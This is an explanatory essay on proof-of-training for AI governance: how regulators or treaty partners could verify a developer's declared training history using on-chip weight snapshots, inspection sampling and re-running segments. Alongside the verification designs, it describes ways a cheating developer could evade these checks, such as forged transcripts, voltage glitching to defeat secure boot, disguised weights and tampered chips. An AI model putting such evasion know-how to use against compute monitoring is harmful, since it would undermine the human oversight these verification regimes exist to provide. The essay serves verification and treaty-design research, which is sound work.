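# Proof of training: can chip records and memorisation tests show that a training history is the only one that fits a model?

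## Training transcripts and what has to be proved

A training transcript is a developer's declared record of how it trained an AI model: the data in the order the training program used them, the code and settings, and the copies of the model saved during training. Since 2021, computer scientists have been looking for ways an outsider could check such a record. They call the developer the Prover and the outsider the Verifier, who may be a regulator, a foreign state or an auditor. The check is hard because a record can fit the finished model and still be false.

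### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. At the start these are random numbers. The training program takes some examples from the dataset, a batch, runs the model on them and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers lie from the right ones. (For a language model, the right answer is the piece of text that actually comes next.) From the loss the program works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one such step as

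W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L(W_{i−1})

where W_i stands for all the weights after step i, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 1, and outputs w·x for an input x, with the squared error (w·x − y)² as its loss. The example x = 1, y = 3 gives a gradient of 2x(w·x − y) = −4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves from 1 to 1.4. A large training run updates billions of weights this way at each step, for thousands or millions of steps.

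Repeating a training run requires both the data and the settings, which developers call hyperparameters. These include the learning rate, the batch size and the exact update rule. They also include the random seed, a number the program uses to generate its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers also routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment of training. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment.

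A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint. A Prover can therefore give the Verifier the hash of a dataset today, without revealing anything about the contents, and hand over the dataset itself a year later. The Verifier can then check whether it is the same dataset.

### Why a regulator or a treaty partner would want the history

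Tests of a finished model can miss abilities that its developer has hidden. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) argue that auditors can target their tests much better if they have the training data. Some rules also concern the training itself. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) lists what a Verifier could establish from a run's history: the total computation, whether the text included code for cyberattacks, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning (training by reward), and combinations of these. He has in mind both governments that oversee companies at home and states that check each other under an agreement.

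*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would cap the computation used in training and have inspectors confirm that the medium-sized runs it still allows use only approved methods. The treaty restricts methods as well because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year, so a fixed cap on computation alone would allow increasingly capable models. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) adds that a covert group could develop a forbidden algorithm on a small secret cluster, but would want the large, monitored clusters to make full use of it, and a review of the training code there could expose it. He also gives examples of restrictions on data, such as limiting computer code to 5% of the training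 data to keep models from becoming good at AI research, and limiting AI-generated text.

Of the eight proposals for international agreements on AI compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), five include at least one such check. Four include some form of cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared workloads. These checks are only planned, and Scher himself writes that the methods of Choi and colleagues need further research before anyone could use them.

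Cheating looks much the same under any of these rules. The Prover trains a model in a forbidden run, then gives the Verifier the record of a permitted run and claims that this run produced the model's weights.

Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely checked records by training each model again and comparing the results would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers together. The results would also not match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly varying order and two repetitions of one run drift apart. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few steps run from a known starting state and a known sequence of batches do come out the same up to rounding. Most proposals rely on this and re-run a sample of segments. Shavit also objects that the Prover may be able to construct a second transcript that leads to the same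 weights, which would be a problem even if computing power were unlimited and re-runs were exact.

### How the problem grew harder

Jia and colleagues began with a milder problem, in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. The real owner can produce the intermediate checkpoints and the order of the batches, which a thief would not have. The same evidence would help a company check that the outside computers it hired did their share of the training. Jia and colleagues called their scheme proof-of-learning. The proof consists of the weights at regular intervals, the indices of the data points used in between, signatures of those data points, and the training settings. They required that checking a proof take no more work on average than training the model, and that forging one take at least as much.

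In a dispute about ownership, the history does not have to be the only possible one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many sequences of steps can join a given start to a given end. Their scheme requires only that a thief cannot find any such sequence with less computation than honest training takes. They argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training forwards. But the scheme did not meet this requirement. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers constructed logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training.

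In March 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard, reversed the situation by treating the party that really did train the model as the suspect. This party, the Prover, has paid for the run, knows every detail of it, and wants to pass it off as a different one. In Shavit's plan, AI chips occasionally log a piece of the weights held in their memory, and the Prover must supply a transcript that explains each logged piece. He used the name proof-of-training-transcript for the task of showing that the reported transcript is the original one. In July he, Choi and Duvenaud separated out the part that concerns only the data and called it proof-of-training-data.

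| Task | Proposed by | What the Prover must show | What a forger has to start with | What a forger may spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Jia and colleagues | That it did the work of training | Final weights, dataset and settings, but not the trainer's random choices | Less than the training cost |
| Proof-of-training-transcript | Shavit | That the reported data and settings are the original ones | The whole true transcript | Possibly more than the training cost |
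| Proof-of-training-data | Choi and colleagues | That the reported data are the original ones | The whole true transcript | Anything computationally feasible |

Shavit regards his task as strictly harder than proof-of-learning for the reasons in the last two columns. A thief who must spend as much as the owner did gains nothing by forging a transcript, but a state that wants a forbidden model may be willing to pay for both the real run and a forged history. The state also has the true transcript, so it can try to alter parts of that instead of inventing a whole history.

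A newer line of work tries to record evidence during training, so that less has to be reconstructed afterwards. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) attach a recording program to the training run. The program signs a chain of fingerprints of the weights and data at every update and replays a few randomly chosen updates. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with up to two billion weights. A Verifier can check both whether a piece of data was used in training and whether it was left out. The guarantee depends on the Prover being unable to tamper with the recorder, and in the fast version of the system they treat this as an engineering assumption.

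### Shavit's definition

Shavit writes a transcript as T = {M, D, W}. M is everything other than the data that is needed to repeat the run, such as the hyperparameters, random seed and loss function. D is the ordered sequence of batches, and W is the set of checkpoints. The true run ends in the weights W_t. A protocol is a pair (R, V). R is the set of rules by which the Prover must train and report, and V is the Verifier's test, which takes a transcript and the final weights and either accepts or rejects.

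Honest Provers must get through. For a true transcript,

Pr[V(T, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₁

with δ₁ small. It cannot be zero, because rounding noise will now and then make an honest run look wrong.

A transcript T′ = {M′, D′, W′} counts as false only if its data or settings differ from the true ones by at least a set amount. For data, the threshold is d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃, where d₁ is the number of data points one would have to insert or delete to turn one sequence into the other. For settings, it is d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄, though Shavit leaves open how to measure d₂. The comparison leaves out the checkpoints, which makes sense because the data and settings together almost determine them.

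The protocol is J-efficient if the test V takes at most J computing time. It is F-hard if no forging method that takes less than F computing time can turn the true transcript into a false one that passes with a probability above 1 − δ₂. If a run took 10²⁵ operations, for example, a Verifier might hope for a J of 10²³, one per cent of the run, and an F of several times 10²⁵, so that even a Prover with twice the run's compute available for forgery would fail. Nobody has such a protocol, and Shavit leaves provably secure and efficient methods to future work.

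Shavit does not fix the size of δ₂. At δ₂ = 0.05, the condition rules out only forgeries that pass more than 95 times in 100, so a protocol could meet it even if a forger fooled the Verifier four times in five. Choi and colleagues set a stricter condition for proof-of-training-data. Their Verifier must reject the work of every computationally feasible forger with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₂ is far below one half. They also drop the threshold on distance, so a single changed data point formally makes a dataset false. In practice, they concentrate on lies about a substantial part of the data, because a check that takes much less computation than training will almost certainly miss a transcript that is wrong in only a few data points.

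### The Prover who cheats only if it expects to get away with it

Whether the weaker condition is good enough depends on the Verifier's opponent. Shavit and Choi et al. both assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Choosing δ₂ is therefore in effect a guess about how much risk of exposure the other side will accept. If a government would not risk exposure at odds worse than one in twenty, a protocol with δ₂ = 0.05 is enough to stop it, though a bolder government would get past it fairly often.

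The assumption also means that a Prover that declines to hand over a transcript incriminates itself, much as a company does when it refuses a financial audit. The Verifier can also benefit from keeping its tests secret. The Prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests will follow, and Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not reveal all its ways of detecting nuclear activity. He thinks the prospect of an unexpected test might deter cheating even if every test is only a rule of thumb. That seems right for the first few inspections, but the Prover will want to know what programs run on its most valuable data, and a test is no longer secret once the Prover has watched it run.

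The assumption does not cover a state that stops pretending to comply. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues states that its detection methods have the same limit, and it relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, harsher measures against open violations.

### Faithful, unique, complete

A Verifier who accepts a transcript may be relying on three separate claims, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

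Faithfulness means that the declared data and settings lead from each checkpoint to the next. The one-weight model was actually trained on the example x = 1, y = 3, which took its weight from 1 to 1.4. Suppose that example was forbidden and the Prover declares x = 1, y = 2 instead. When the Verifier repeats the step with the declared example, it gets a gradient of −2 and a new weight of 1.2, not 1.4, so it detects the false declaration.

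If the Prover instead declares x = 2, y = 3, the gradient is 2 · 2 · (2 − 3) = −4, and the weight moves to 1.4, exactly as in the true run. This transcript is false but still faithful, so the Verifier could repeat every step to the last digit and find nothing wrong. Excluding this case requires uniqueness, which means that the Prover cannot find a different transcript that would produce the same weights if followed. Choi and colleagues name faithfulness and uniqueness as the two conditions that any working protocol has to meet, and most of their tools address faithfulness.

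In a real model, the substitute data would have to match billions of gradient values, not just one. Shavit similarly notes that a logged piece of the weights is one of an astronomical number of possible values and is the nearly deterministic result of the settings and the data. He infers that it would plausibly be very hard to find another legitimate transcript that leads to it. This inference is reasonable, but it is not a proof, because determinism means only that each transcript leads to one set of weights. Two different transcripts could still lead to the same weights.

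The remaining claim is completeness, that nothing undeclared was also used. Within a single run, it adds little to faithfulness and uniqueness. If the Prover slipped extra examples into a batch, the true transcript would include them and the declared one would not, so a Verifier who had established both faithfulness and uniqueness would already have ruled this out. Weaker evidence, such as signs in the weights that the model recently saw the declared data, does not show that it saw nothing else. Liu and Sharma make this objection to memorisation tests, which they find poor at detecting added data.

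Even a perfect proof that one model has one training history doesn't show whether the Prover trained another model on other chips, so a transcript alone cannot rule out undeclared runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. The Verifier has to confirm that declared uses of computing power are what the Prover claims, and separately that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. For known data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out, so that the Prover must later account for all of it with declared workloads.

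Cryptographers use "completeness" differently, to mean that honest Provers pass the test. Liu and Sharma use it in that sense, as do Nguyen and colleagues. This sense corresponds to Shavit's condition with δ₁.

### What "the only one" can mean

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue of verification methods, states the question of uniqueness most bluntly. In its entry on proof-of-training-transcript, the verifier is given a transcript and pieces of the weights from individual chips, and the task is to prove that this transcript is "the only feasible one" that leads to those pieces. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium and allow one to three years for development. Their notes add that its robustness against adversaries is unclear, and that it may be impossible to know that a transcript is the only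 feasible one. One to three years is a sensible estimate for building the checks, but not for learning how to prove uniqueness, if that can be done at all.

How serious the doubt is depends on what "only" means. In the strictest sense, it means that no other transcript fits the model. For a large model this is almost certainly false, if only because there are vastly more possible datasets than possible sets of weights. Rounding also causes two honest repetitions of the same training step to produce slightly different weights. A Verifier has to tolerate this difference, called the reproduction error, so it will also accept any change to the data whose effect is smaller than that error.

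A more useful sense of uniqueness is that nobody can find another transcript with a feasible amount of computation. Hashes are unique in this way. Infinitely many files share each fingerprint, yet nobody can produce two that do, and people rely on this to protect money and state secrets. F-hardness is an attempt to say the same about training, but there is less evidence for it. Cryptographers designed hash functions to resist this kind of search and have attacked them for decades, whereas nobody designed gradient descent to be hard to forge, and attempts to forge it go back only a few years. Choi and colleagues accordingly say that their methods are not provably robust and offer them as an opening proposal. Scher and Thiergart's doubt applies strongly here, because a Verifier can know that the known forgeries fail but not that a rival's best mathematicians have failed to find a new one.

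The third sense is that no other transcript differs from the true one by more than a set amount. Shavit's thresholds δ₃ and δ₄ build this into the definition, and a practical claim of uniqueness will nearly always combine it with a limit on cost. The right amount depends on the rule being checked. Under the proposed limit of 5% computer code, a Prover that used 10% in a dataset of ten trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) would have to disguise 500 billion of them, so a fairly coarse check could be enough. A ban on a particular kind of data, such as exploit code, requires a much smaller amount. Liu and Sharma cite 2025 work by Souly and colleagues, which found that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough to corrupt a language model, however large the dataset. Shavit's measure counts insertions and deletions and gives such samples no extra weight,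 so a transcript could be very close to the truth by that measure and still leave out the data that mattered. Choi and colleagues list several alternative measures for different purposes but do not choose among them.

### Unique under which rules?

A Prover can forge a transcript for any model, without any computation, by claiming that the logged weights were the random starting values and that training had not yet begun. Shavit gives this as a trivial example in a footnote, and Choi and colleagues write it as W₀ = W\*, where W₀ stands for the starting weights and W\* for the final ones. This transcript has no data and no segments, so the Verifier has nothing to re-run and no check of faithfulness can fail.

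If any starting point is allowed, no transcript is unique, regardless of the mathematics of gradient descent. There are also subtler ways to exploit the choice of starting point. Jia and colleagues describe a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps and then claims to have had a lucky initialisation. Shavit describes a Prover that reports one long run as many short ones, each "initialised" where the previous one stopped, so that every piece stays below a limit on computation.

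The remedy is to restrict which runs count as acceptable, as R does in Shavit's pair (R, V). He proposes that every run must begin from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. The Verifier can then run the generator and compare the results, so the Prover cannot pass off a finished model as the starting weights. Choi and colleagues also tie the seed to the dataset, to stop the Prover from choosing a convenient one. "The only transcript" therefore always means the only one that the agreed rules permit, and verifiers using different rules could reach different verdicts on the same weights.

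These restrictions also apply to honest developers. Jia and colleagues observe that most models start from the weights of an earlier model rather than from random values. They propose a chain of trust in which each model's proof refers to its predecessor's. The chances of acceptance multiply along the chain, so if an honest developer passes each check with a probability of 99%, a model at the end of five links passes with a probability of about 95%. Shavit also suggests that the Prover commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know which weights it would have to explain. He concedes that it is not obvious how to do this for online reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it trains.

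## Recording weight shards on individual chips

Besides agreed rules on starting weights, the Verifier needs to compare the transcript with weights that the Prover did not choose. Otherwise, the Prover could train a forbidden model and a permitted one, then hand over a true record of the permitted one. In Shavit's plan, the chips log their weights at moments the Prover cannot predict, and the Prover has to explain the logged weights.

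### From chip memory to a logged hash

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces, called weight shards, and store one in each chip's fast memory. A shard contains millions or billions of values. The chip updates these values after every training step, so its memory always holds part of the model's latest weights.

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. At every clock cycle, with a very small probability, the firmware briefly pauses the chip's work. The chip then sends a copy of its shard, written ω, to its host (the ordinary processor that manages it), and the Prover keeps the copy in its own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of ω on the chip. For a shard of a billion weights, the copy takes up about two gigabytes and the hash a few dozen bytes. The copy, or its hash, is called a weight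 snapshot.

The Prover must not be able to alter the hash afterwards. The firmware can write it to permanent memory on the chip that no other program can write to, which suits a data centre without outside connections. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with a secret key, send it to a server the Verifier trusts, and resume work only when the server acknowledges it. Later the Verifier asks the Prover for the shard that produced the hash, and only the original ω will match.

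The firmware has to take snapshots at random times because the Prover could otherwise prepare for them. If it always took them at noon, the Prover could load the weights of a harmless model a minute earlier and put the real ones back afterwards. In Shavit's scheme, the chance of a snapshot in the next minute is always the same, however recently the last one was taken. He also considers letting a trusted server order the snapshots, which could then be less frequent. But the order would have to travel through the Prover's network, and the Prover could swap the weights before passing the order on.

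### Finding the weights and trusting the firmware

The firmware has to copy the part of memory that holds the weights, and different training programs keep them in different places. Shavit suggests that the chip log the regions that supposedly contain the weights, along with a copy of the compiled program. The Verifier could later match this program to the Prover's source code and work out where the program stored the weights. A more intrusive option is to have the chip run only training programs that a server trusted by the Verifier has checked and signed, much as Apple's devices run only signed programs.

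A Prover could also write its program to disguise the weights, for instance by scrambling them in memory and unscrambling each piece just before use. Baker and colleagues list locating models and data despite such disguises as an unsolved problem in on-chip verification.

AI chips are also used for climate models and other scientific computing, where there are no weights to log. Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell such work from training, so he accepts that some chips will have to be exempt. He would also like to exempt some chips for teaching and small experiments. The system then guarantees only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. This is a serious gap, because a Prover planning a forbidden run will want to use the exempt chips. Chips that only run a finished model are easier to handle, since the firmware can log that model's weights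 in the same way.

The Prover has to keep transcripts of every training run on the monitored chips, including small ones, because without a matching transcript the Verifier cannot tell whether a shard comes from a very large run or a student's experiment.

The Verifier must also be sure that the chip really ran the logging firmware. Many chips have secure boot, which blocks any firmware without an approved digital signature. The chipmaker would have to sign only firmware that logs snapshots, and the chip would have to reject older versions that do not. Since a Prover might delay the update until shortly before an inspection, chips may need to report their firmware version earlier. Nvidia, a chipmaker, used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on one of its graphics cards. The precedent is mixed, because the news report that Shavit cites is about Nvidia having to reinstate the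 limit. The chipmaker may also be working with the Prover, which is a realistic worry when the Prover is a state with its own chip industry.

### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier does not need to inspect every chip. A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to demand the transcript behind it, so the sample only has to be large enough to include, with high probability, at least one chip that logged one. Inspectors visit the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site. They compare the serial number with a register of who owns which chip, read out the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as

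s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · (T_m/T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips inspected per monitoring period | About 63 |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Operations in the run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | Operations one chip can do per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| C | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
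| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |

The term H/(aT) is the number of chips that the run needs, and dividing it by C gives their share of the stock. The term 1 − e^(−f·T_m) is the probability that a chip has logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. The product of the two, q, is the probability that a randomly chosen chip gives the run away. Over the whole run, the Verifier makes sT/T_m inspections, and all of them miss with a probability of (1 − q)^(sT/T_m). Requiring this to be at most 1 − p gives the formula. (In the appendix of Shavit's paper, the last line of the derivation has the inequality sign the wrong way round; the version in the main text is correct.)

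In the example, a Prover has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips working for a year, which is 0.314% of the stock. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have logged something within a month, so q is about 0.00298. The ratio of the logarithms is then 771. Multiplying this by 30/365 gives about 63 inspections a month, or 771 a year.

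The 90% is the chance of catching the run at some point in the year, and the chance in a single month is only about 17%. On average, 2.4 of the 771 inspected chips will have taken part in the run, so the verdict depends on very few chips.

The formula also leaves out the first H operations of a run, where H is the most a rule allows. A snapshot from that stretch isn't evidence of a violation, because the Prover could have stopped at H. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H, which include another H operations whose snapshots would be evidence. To catch every run by the time it reaches 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the Verifier would have to put half that figure into the formula, which doubles the number of inspections to about 1,540 a year.

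The figures for 2026 require assumptions. Suppose that a frontier run now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about fifty times as many as in the example, that a large developer owns a million chips, and that each chip still delivers 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* bases its calculations on a single cluster of 200,000 chips.) Newer chips are rated at more than twice that speed, but training does not use their full capacity. The other values stay the same.

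| Run to be caught | Operations | Chips owned | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's example | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 100,000 | 771 |
| Assumed frontier run of 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000,000 | 152 |
| Run of the old size in the new stock | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,000,000 | 7,720 |
| Run of the old capability in the new stock | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1,000,000 | 208,000 |

In the last row, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year for three years. Under these assumptions, the largest runs have become easier to catch because they occupy a larger share of the chips. If a treaty instead forbids a fixed level of capability, inspectors would soon have to examine a fifth of all chips every year. Shavit foresaw this trend but thought that the runs of greatest concern would probably be those near the frontier, which will stay easy to detect. That may be true for a limit on ever larger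 models, but not for a ban on a dangerous ability that takes less computation to train every year.

A Prover gains little by changing the length of the run. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to find one of them, but there are more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching the run a hundredfold lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

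Several Provers could also contribute a few chips each to a joint run, so an international Verifier would have to treat the world's chips as one stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The estimate probably needs updating, because Baker and colleagues cite a figure of nearly four million for the data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone.

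More frequent snapshots would make each inspection more informative, but they slow down training. The chips in a large run work in step, so when one freezes, the others may have to wait. If the assumed frontier run lasts 90 days, it needs about 64,000 chips. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, one of them will freeze every 13 seconds. If each pause took one second and held up the whole run, the Prover would lose about 7% of its training time. With a tenth as many snapshots, the loss falls to 0.7%, while the number of inspections rises from 148 to about 556 a year. The lower frequency seems better for a run of this size, which suggests that the frequency should vary between clusters.

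### What one shard proves

A snapshot records what was in one chip's memory at one moment. It is useful because any transcript the Prover offers must reproduce those values. The Verifier can't learn anything from the snapshot alone about the data, the rest of the model or even how many other shards there are.

The Verifier needs two separate comparisons to check this, because the reproduction error means it cannot just repeat the run, hash the result and compare the two hashes. A difference of even one bit in the shard produces a completely different hash, so even an honest Prover would almost always fail.

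The Prover first supplies the original weight shard, ω, to chips that both sides trust, and its hash must match the logged hash exactly. The trusted chips then load the last checkpoint before the snapshot and repeat the declared training steps up to the snapshot. They extract the same shard from the result, ω′, and check that its distance from ω is below a tolerance ε. The hash check prevents the Prover from replacing the shard after the fact, and the distance check ties the shard to the declared data.

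An interrupt may also arrive during an update, when part of the shard has its new values and the rest still has the old ones. The Verifier would then have to compare each part with the weights before and after the step.

### The weights that the Verifier does not see

A single shard does not constrain most of the model's weights, so the Prover could look for a false transcript that ends in different weights, Ŵ, which agree with the true weights only on that shard. Adding a second weight to the previous section's one-weight model shows how this might work. The output is now v·w·x, and the logged shard contains w but not v. In the true run, both weights start at 1. The gradient for w is now 2·v·x·(v·w·x − y), so the example x = 1, y = 3 again gives −4 and moves w to 1.4.

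The Prover now declares y = 4.5 and claims that v started at 0.5. The gradient for w is 2 · 0.5 · (0.5 − 4.5) = −4, so w again moves to 1.4 and the shard matches. A snapshot of v would have shown that the claim was false, since v goes from 1 to 1.4 in the true run and from 0.5 to 1.3 in the false one.

Over many steps this becomes much harder, because v must follow its own gradients and the Prover cannot choose it afresh each time. If an agreed seed determines the starting weights, the Prover cannot choose even the initial v. Shavit similarly argues, informally, that faking the unseen weights is likely to be as hard as faking a transcript for the whole model, assuming the shard includes weights from more than one layer.

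A Prover that starts from scratch must then find a valid training history for the smaller network that the shard represents, without a true transcript of that network to work from. If it starts from the true transcript, it has to invent data that produce exactly the right inputs and gradients at the edges of the shard, with a sensible loss that falls over time. Inventing the surrounding layers does not avoid the problem, because those layers need a valid training history of their own and must also supply the right inputs and gradients to the shard.

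The argument makes it plausible that forging a transcript for the shard is hard, but not that it is as hard as forging one for all the weights. It can't be harder, because a transcript that matches all the weights also matches the shard. It may well be easier, because the forger can adjust the unseen weights without having to match them. If a model is spread evenly over 64 chips, one shard holds less than 2% of the weights. A snapshot also records only one moment, so the forger only has to reach ω at the right step, without reproducing the shard's true path. The assumption about layers may also fail, because the Prover decides how to split the model and could, in principle, give a chip only part of a single layer, unless the agreed rules forbid it.

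The Verifier should rarely have to rely on one shard, though, because Shavit's scheme requires the Prover to report every snapshot that its chips log, with a transcript for each. The assumed frontier run would produce about 6,400 snapshots a day. With the model spread over 64 chips and many copies training in parallel, each part of the model would appear about a hundred times a day. A false transcript would have to match all of these snapshots. If the Prover leaves some out and an inspector finds an unreported hash on a chip, that is already a violation.

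The Prover might try to avoid this by assigning the snapshots to many invented runs, so that each false transcript has to match only a few. But every invented run of a large model would need its own chips and months of training, and the total computation would soon exceed what the Prover's chips could have done. If the invented models were small, the recorded shard would make up most of each one, leaving the Prover little to adjust. Seeing only a shard of the model is therefore a smaller weakness than it first appears, as long as the Verifier adds up the declared computation and the chips' logs are accurate.

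### Chips in the owner's hands

The chips are in the Prover's own building, where the Prover can open them, heat them or connect instruments to them. Shavit concedes that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat both secure boot and a chip's signed reports about itself. In the most common attack of this kind, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the new firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. An attacker who extracts the chip's secret key can sign invented hashes.

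The record of such protections is mixed at best, according to Baker and colleagues. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for protected computing. Baker and colleagues also note that Nvidia's AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions, a feature the experts they interviewed often recommended. But some products have improved. For example, up-to-date iPhones are much harder to break into than iPhones were ten years ago.

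Shavit replies that the Verifier can inspect the chips afterwards. Most attacks on hardware require physical damage that would be nearly impossible to hide, particularly if the chips' packaging shows when someone has opened it. Tampering would stop the logging but leave evidence, and the random sample would very likely include at least one damaged chip.

This works well against attackers who have to drill into chips or probe their circuits, but less well against attacks that leave the chip intact. A software flaw or a brief voltage disturbance need not leave a mark, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from a chip's power use or timing. If someone built a backdoor into the whole series at the factory, the inspector may also have no clean chip to compare with. In a 2026 paper cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Ilhan and colleagues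 reviewed ways to verify chip design and manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They considered attacks such as hidden changes to the chemical make-up of transistors and the substitution of a whole chip inside its package, which nobody can repair once the chips are in use.

For a run on tampered chips, the probability of finding a snapshot is replaced in the sampling formula by d, the probability that the inspector recognises the tampering. In Shavit's example, the Verifier needs about 1,470 inspections a year if d is one half and about 7,330 if d is one tenth. If the attack leaves no trace, no number of inspections is enough. If the examination wrongly reported tampering in 1% of chips, 771 inspections would produce about eight false alarms, compared with two or three inspected chips that took part in the run.

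Petrie and Aarne note that someone has apparently defeated certain Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large fraction of a data centre's chips, especially under constant video surveillance. Their argument is convincing for a run on 64,000 chips, but in Shavit's example the Prover has to tamper with only 314.

Baker and colleagues conclude that secure boot is usable only if both physical and digital tampering would leave evidence, and that the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, and they calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspection makes tampering risky for a company that buys its chips from someone else. It offers much less protection against a state that can influence the factory or design attacks that leave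 no visible damage, so in that case the Verifier would also need evidence from outside the chip.

### Separate processors that read the memory

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and allow one to five years for it. By "medium" they mean that the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve within a year. They assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They think the method is probably worth trying on existing chips, even though the security of those chips is uncertain.

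A second, simpler processor could do the logging, which would reduce reliance on the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call this a guarantee processor and would seal it with the AI chip in an enclosure that reveals tampering. Because the guarantee processor does not have to be fast, its designers could publish the plans and let all sides check them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such add-on processors would take two to five years to develop.

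The simplest version would plug into a free expansion slot in the server. Nvidia's chips already allow other devices to read their memory directly, so the processor could take snapshots without a new AI chip. But the data would pass through several other components, and a sophisticated Prover might feed the processor false values. Nvidia's current protection for confidential computing also blocks this access, so the company would probably have to change that protection. A modified network card could also read the memory, and would be harder to bypass because the chip needs the card to exchange data with other servers.

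Building the processor into the AI chip would give the most reliable view of the memory, but it would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips no longer matter for frontier training. The total is about four to eight years from when manufacturers begin.

In the 2025 workshop paper *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes placing a small open-source chip directly beneath the memory stacks. It would observe all traffic to and from the memory and could certify snapshots of the contents. It could also recompute a random sample of the operations to check that the AI chip is doing what the Prover declared. This would prevent values from being falsified on their way to an outside reader. However, the firmware would still have to work out which of the contents are weights, and the Verifier would have to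 trust whoever assembles the stack.

Nobody has deployed any of these systems for verifying AI training. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures a chip's power use and does not read its memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, lists designing a reliable way to log a chip's operations as a research task. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on a related approach that uses the security features of existing processors to sign a record of the code and data loaded for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that such signed records still need research and development before regulators could rely on them for AI chips.

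Two other projects from 2026 try to learn about a chip without trusting its logs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws, which could help identify training on chips that the Prover has declared exempt. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests whether a chip holds certain data in its memory by measuring how quickly it can access them, since data stored elsewhere take longer to arrive. Neither method records the weights, and the second offers no cryptographic proof of what the chip computed.

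## Re-running parts of the training

To check the transcript against a logged weight shard, the Verifier has to repeat some of the declared training. This check is the core of proof-of-learning, and most later proposals still depend on it.

### The check step by step

The Prover's record has a checkpoint for every k steps, and the settings and hashes of the data for the steps in between. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the Prover also signs and timestamps the record, so that it cannot rewrite it later. The Verifier then checks a segment in four steps:
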